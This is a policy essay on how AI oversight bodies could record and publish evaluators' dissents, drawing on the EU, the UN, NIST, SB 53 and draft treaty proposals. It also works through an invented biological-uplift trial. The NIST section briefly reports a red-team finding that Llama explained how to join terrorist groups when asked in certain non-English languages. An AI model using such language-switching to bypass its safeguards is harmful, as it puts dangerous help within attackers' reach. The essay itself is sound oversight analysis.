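The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises companies that provide general-purpose AI models and publishes guidance for them. A separate panel of independent scientific experts can formally alert it to a dangerous model. The closest thing to a dissent rule for the Office's own officials is in the EU's Staff Regulations. An official who considers an order irregular can object in writing, and the superior must reply in writing. This rule might cover an order to delete a sentence from a test report, but probably not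 a disagreement over what the test showed.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a clearer duty to report disagreement. Its 40 members assess existing research and do not test models. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says the panel's mandate is to document "international scientific consensus and disagreements". But a disclaimer describes the report as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full, and does not say which points members rejected.

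Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that this plays down disagreement. They want the panel to explain how it handles minority positions and how much agreement counts as consensus, and to print competing views with the basis for each. Britain's delegate made a similar request in February, urging the new members to agree on how to manage differences of opinion and to publish the procedure, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). In the panel's defence, it produced the report within four months of its first meeting. It has time to adopt such a procedure before its first comprehensive report, which is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

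The UN's scientific panel on AI could borrow a procedure for recording dissent from the International AI Safety Report, a research review that Britain commissioned and that the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, led. The review's principles, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, allow authors to note dissenting views when differences persist. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) also mentioned notes of dissenting opinions. Its proposal would have let an advisory council amend the wording of the panel's report by a two-thirds vote, which would have made such notes more important.

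These rules suit scientists who review published research, because those who lose an argument on the panel can write an article about it. Evaluators at a national institute often cannot publish their objections, because the evidence belongs to a company or is classified.

### The American study that never came out

In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety organisation. The targets included Meta's Llama language model and a tool that generates video avatars. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that the teams found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Llama, for example, would explain how to join terrorist groups if the request was in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The researchers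 also found some categories in NIST's risk framework too vague to use.

They wrote a report, but NIST did not publish it. WIRED disclosed this in August 2025, citing people who said that officials had wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and its parent department declined to comment. One of the participants confirms in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the report never appeared, and invites readers to draw their own conclusions from the date, January 2025. So it is well established that NIST withheld the report, but the evidence for its motive comes mostly from anonymous sources. A former NIST employee also told WIRED that publishing such work had been very difficult under President Biden.

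A list of 139 working attacks would help attackers, so it was reasonable not to publish everything. But NIST could have published the number of attacks, the types of system affected and the criticism of its framework. In July 2025 the Trump administration's own AI plan called for this kind of testing.

The study's findings went unpublished even though no expert disputed them. A procedure that covers only disputed findings would have missed this case, so staff also need a way to challenge a decision not to publish.

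### What an AI body would hold

AI companies already share a lot of sensitive material with government testing bodies. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave the UK institute test models with their guardrails removed, prototypes of its safeguards and internal policy guidance. teiss' *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* reports that Anthropic gave CAISI unreleased models and detailed documents about known vulnerabilities.

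An international inspectorate would probably hold more secrets. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes visits to AI developers to check that they run authorised code and use proper safeguards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a register of AI chips, their owners and their locations. It also considers having a trusted data centre repeat parts of a company's work to confirm what the company's chips were doing. That would require access to code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which could become as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

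The last column of this table is only a rough guide.

| Material | Possible harm from release | How long the danger lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone with enough chips could run the model and remove its safeguards | Until equally capable models are freely available |
| Security flaws | Attackers could use them | Until users install a fix |
| Biological test results | Detailed answers could help someone make a weapon | Possibly decades |
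| Cyber test results | Working attacks could reach criminals | Weeks to years |
| Chip locations | Thieves or hostile states could target data centres | As long as the chips stay there |
| Company secrets | Competitors could copy methods, and firms might stop cooperating | Often a few years |

Some information stays dangerous much longer than other information, so a single secrecy period for everything makes little sense. An oversight body could publish a dispute about a security flaw in full once users had installed the fix, but keep the details of a biological test secret indefinitely.

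### Whom the AI whistleblower laws protect

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects employees of companies that train the most advanced AI models. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026) explains that the strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must let certain employees, mainly those responsible for managing serious risks, report a catastrophic danger anonymously inside the company. The employee gets monthly updates on the investigation, and officers and directors get quarterly summaries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

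An oversight body that only tests models is not a developer, so these provisions do not protect its staff. California's general whistleblower law is broader. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, that law covers all industries and protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. But a state official who disputes a test result has not necessarily seen a violation, and the law would usually not cover an international inspector.

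The EU's reporting tool is also meant for people outside the oversight body. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) describes its intended users as people professionally connected to AI providers, such as employees, contractors and shareholders. They can write to the AI Office anonymously in any official EU language. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* warned that legal protection would begin only in August 2026, about eight months after the tool opened. An AI Office evaluator who used the tool to complain about the Office would be complaining to their own employer.

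SB 53's monthly updates and quarterly summaries are still worth copying. Whelan waited more than ten weeks for an answer to his first letter to the OPCW's Director-General. Under a similar rule, he would have received two updates in that time.

### Whistleblowers in the proposals for AI treaties

Proposals for international agreements treat whistleblowers mostly as a way to catch cheats. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, including a whistleblower programme. Hundreds of people work on a large AI model, so a company or state that broke the rules would need many of them to keep quiet.

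Baker and colleagues' main practical idea is to let employees report anonymously. The inspected side would regularly send relevant employees to a building that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so nobody watching could tell who had reported something. The two sides would agree beforehand on what employees may disclose, and employees could not hand over code, data or models. But Baker and colleagues admit that a determined violator might confine the secret to a few loyal people.

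*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would cancel secrecy agreements that block protected reports, forbid retaliation against whistleblowers, and offer them and their families asylum. According to its commentary, the IAEA's inspection system has no explicit protection for informants whose own governments retaliate against them.

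The draft covers public officials and anyone else with relevant information, which might include staff of its new inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body. But they would have to report a violation of the treaty or another activity that seriously risks human extinction. An inspector could probably meet that test by reporting that colleagues had wrongly cleared a company, but not by reporting that they had wrongly accused one. The Douma inspectors would have failed the test because their complaint was that the evidence for an attack was too weak. The ban on retaliation applies to the member states, and the draft does not explain how it would bind the inspectorate as an employer.

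The inspectorate's governing council would begin with two members, the United States and China. Each could veto the inspectorate's decisions, and the inspectorate would have to share all the information it received or produced with both governments. Managers would then find it hard to hide a dissent from either government, but dissenters would have to assume that both knew their names.

### A procedure for an AI body

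The design below combines parts of the systems above with some new parts. Its deadlines are guesses, so an oversight body should test them on a few old disputes before adopting them.

1. **Record.** The evaluator files a dissent in a log that staff can add to but not delete from. A short statement explains the disagreement, and a sealed annex holds any dangerous evidence. An outside custodian keeps an encrypted copy without the key. The evaluator gets a receipt with a "hash", a string of characters that would no longer match the file if anyone altered it.
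2. **Reply.** The manager responsible answers each point in writing within five working days, normally before the body publishes the finding. If the manager misses the deadline, the dissent goes to reviewers automatically.
3. **Review.** Three cleared experts outside the chain of command examine the dispute within ten working days. As at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one comes from the dissenter's list. If the head of the body rejects their advice, he or she must give written reasons.
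4. **Escalation.** The dissenter or the reviewers can then go to a small confidential committee of members. These would be member states' representatives at an international body, or perhaps legislators at a national one. They can order another test or attach the dissent to the report, but cannot rewrite a technical finding.
5. **Public notice.** When the body publishes a finding, or decides not to, it announces how many experts dissented, how many had seen the evidence and the general subject.
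6. **Redacted summary.** An officer from outside the testing division removes dangerous details and publishes the rest within 30 days. The dissenter can challenge the cuts, and each cut has a date for reconsideration.
7. **Protection.** The body may not punish anyone for a dissent made in good faith, even a mistaken one, and the dissenter does not have to allege misconduct. If the body later disciplines that person, it must prove to an outside tribunal that it had another reason. Taking secret files out of the secure system remains an offence.

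The custodian's copy matters because a hash, which can prove that someone changed a document, cannot restore a deleted one. With a copy elsewhere, an order like the one to "remove all traces" of Henderson's study from the OPCW's registry would achieve little.

The public notice should not need anyone's approval. If managers or governments had to vote for it, they could suppress a dissent by doing nothing.

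### An invented case

Suppose an international agency tests whether an unreleased model helps novices with biological work. Under the agency's rule, the model is below the danger threshold if it raises their success rate on a harmless stand-in task by less than 15 percentage points. In the test, 12 of 30 novices succeed with the model, and 9 of another 30 succeed without it. The difference is 10 points, so the draft report puts the model below the threshold.

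One evaluator objects that the groups were too small. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of differences compatible with the data, runs from −14 to +34 points. Even if the two groups had done equally well, the trial could not have ruled out an increase of 23 points. She also objects that the team tested the model with its safeguards on, so the results show little about what someone could do with a stolen copy. She files a one-page statement and puts two transcripts in the sealed annex.

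The head of testing replies four days later that the agency always uses groups of 30, and that customers will get only the version with safeguards. The evaluator is not satisfied. The reviewers accept her point about the numbers but disagree among themselves about the safeguards. They recommend calling the result inconclusive and repeating the trial with 150 people in each group and the safeguards off.

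The agency's head accepts the new wording but rejects the second trial, because it would take three months and the company wants to release the model in two weeks. The evaluator appeals. The committee, without the member from the company's home country, orders the trial. The agency announces that one of the nine experts who saw the evidence disputed a biological finding over sample size and test conditions, and that reviewers partly agreed.

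In the second trial, 48 of 150 people succeed with the model and 45 of 150 without it. The interval now runs from −8 to +12 points, so the model is below the threshold. The first trial's conclusion was correct, but the evaluator was right that the trial could not show this.

Outsiders could follow that dispute without seeing a transcript. But if the evaluator had argued that one answer supplied a missing step in making a pathogen, the public summary could include little more than the fact that experts disagreed about how useful the answer was. Readers would then have to trust the reviewers. The procedure also could not stop the company from releasing the model during the second trial, since that would depend on the agency's legal powers.

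### Holding reports in escrow

Some evaluators will be afraid to be the first to report a concern. *Information Escrows* (2012), by Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic, proposes letting people deposit reports with an intermediary, who passes a report on only if others deposit similar ones. Callisto, an American non-profit, uses the idea to match reports of sexual assault that name the same perpetrator.

An AI body could match dissents by the finding they dispute. The filers would not know about each other, so two matching reports would be better evidence than a petition that one person wrote and another signed. Requiring more reports would reduce false alarms but miss more wrong findings. Suppose eight experts have seen the evidence, and each independently has a 30% chance of filing if the finding is wrong and a 5% chance if it is right. Requiring two reports would flag a wrong finding about 74% of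 the time and a right one about 6% of the time. Requiring three would lower those figures to about 45% and 0.6%.

| Reports needed | Chance that escrow opens if the finding is wrong | Chance if the finding is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 34% |
| 2 | 74% | 6% |
| 3 | 45% | 0.6% |

Requiring two reports removes most false alarms but misses about a quarter of the wrong findings. With only three experts, it would miss more than three-quarters of them. If only one person understands the subject, as Henderson said was true of the engineering at Douma, the escrow would probably never open.

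Reviewing a false alarm takes a few days, while a missed danger could do far more harm, so escrow should supplement the ordinary procedure rather than replace it. A report should also not simply sit in escrow while the body publishes the finding. A few days before publication, the intermediary could ask the evaluator whether to file the dissent alone, keep waiting or withdraw it.

Managers could try to expose a real dissent by filing a fake one. The intermediary should therefore check who is filing and send matched reports to the reviewers without names.

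### Ways to defeat the procedure

Managers who cannot delete a dissent could remove the dissenter's access to the evidence, much as Whelan lost his place in the Douma investigation. The body should preserve that access until the review ends. Managers could also classify the statement too highly for any reviewer to read, so someone outside the testing division should decide its classification. The rule on unpublished reports would have exposed the NIST decision, provided someone had finished the study and logged it.

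Stopping managers from choosing agreeable evaluators is harder. The visits that Baker and colleagues propose could help if a body used them for its own staff. After each major test, an independent officer could interview every evaluator for the same length of time and ask whether the report left anything out. Evaluators might answer a routine question even if they would never file a formal dissent.

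A member state could also refuse security clearances to the reviewers, so the body should have a pool of cleared experts from several countries ready before any dispute begins. It could block the committee, so the committee should decide by majority and exclude the state whose company or conduct is at issue. Exclusion would not work under the draft treaty's two-member council, because it would leave the excluded member's rival to decide alone. That council could also recall the inspectorate's head, and a head who remembered Bustani's dismissal might avoid a fight with either government.

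A state might also encourage its nationals on the staff to file weak dissents, then quote those dissents to discredit the body. The reviewers' published conclusions would help readers judge them. But no procedure can force a powerful state to cooperate. The United States voted against the UN panel's membership, according to UNRIC, even though the panel has no inspection powers. Access to an American company's secrets would be much more contentious.

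The procedure also lets more people read dangerous material, which makes a leak more likely. If each new reader has a 1% chance of leaking it, three reviewers and the officer who prepares the summary add a risk of about 4%. Letting seven committee members read it too would raise that to about 10%. The committee should therefore normally read only the evaluator's statement and the reviewers' conclusions. Model weights should never go into the annex. The evaluator can identify the file, and the reviewers can examine it on the secure system where it is already stored.

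Someone could combine several summaries that are harmless on their own to work out which model has a particular weakness. The officer who checks a summary should compare it with earlier ones, and may sometimes have to delay it.

### Objections to publishing the number of dissents

Many readers will misunderstand the number of dissents. As the Bayesian example showed, two dissents can be reassuring or alarming, depending on how many experts stayed silent and whether they felt safe to speak. Publishing how many people saw the evidence would help readers work out how many stayed silent, but not whether they felt safe to speak. A body could also publish the results of an anonymous staff survey about fear of reprisals, though frightened staff might not trust the survey either.

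Publishing the number of dissents may also lead a director who wants to report none to pressure staff to settle their differences quietly. The body's members should therefore avoid treating a low number as good management. A count also gives a minor complaint about wording the same weight as a warning about a biological weapon. Publishing the subject of each dissent and the reviewers' conclusion helps with this.

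Companies and governments would use dissents selectively. A company whose model failed a test would quote the one evaluator who thought it should have passed. This is a real drawback, but the company might hear about the disagreement anyway, and an official notice would at least include the reviewers' answer.

A stronger objection is security, because a notice that experts disagree about a model's biological risk might encourage someone to try that model. If the danger is specific and the developer can fix it, the body should delay the notice for a fixed period and tell the committee why. If the model is already available to download, a fix may be impossible, and the body might have to describe the subject of the disagreement only as "misuse".

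The US Food and Drug Administration offers a partial precedent, since it has long published the votes of its outside advisers. In November 2020, ten of eleven advisers rejected the main evidence that the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The agency approved the drug anyway in 2021, and the public could see that it had gone against its advisers. But those advisers were prominent outsiders who voted in public. A junior evaluator in a team of four has much less protection, because even an anonymous notice of dissent would practically identify them to colleagues. For teams that small, the body could combine the dissent counts from several tests and publish the total every six months.
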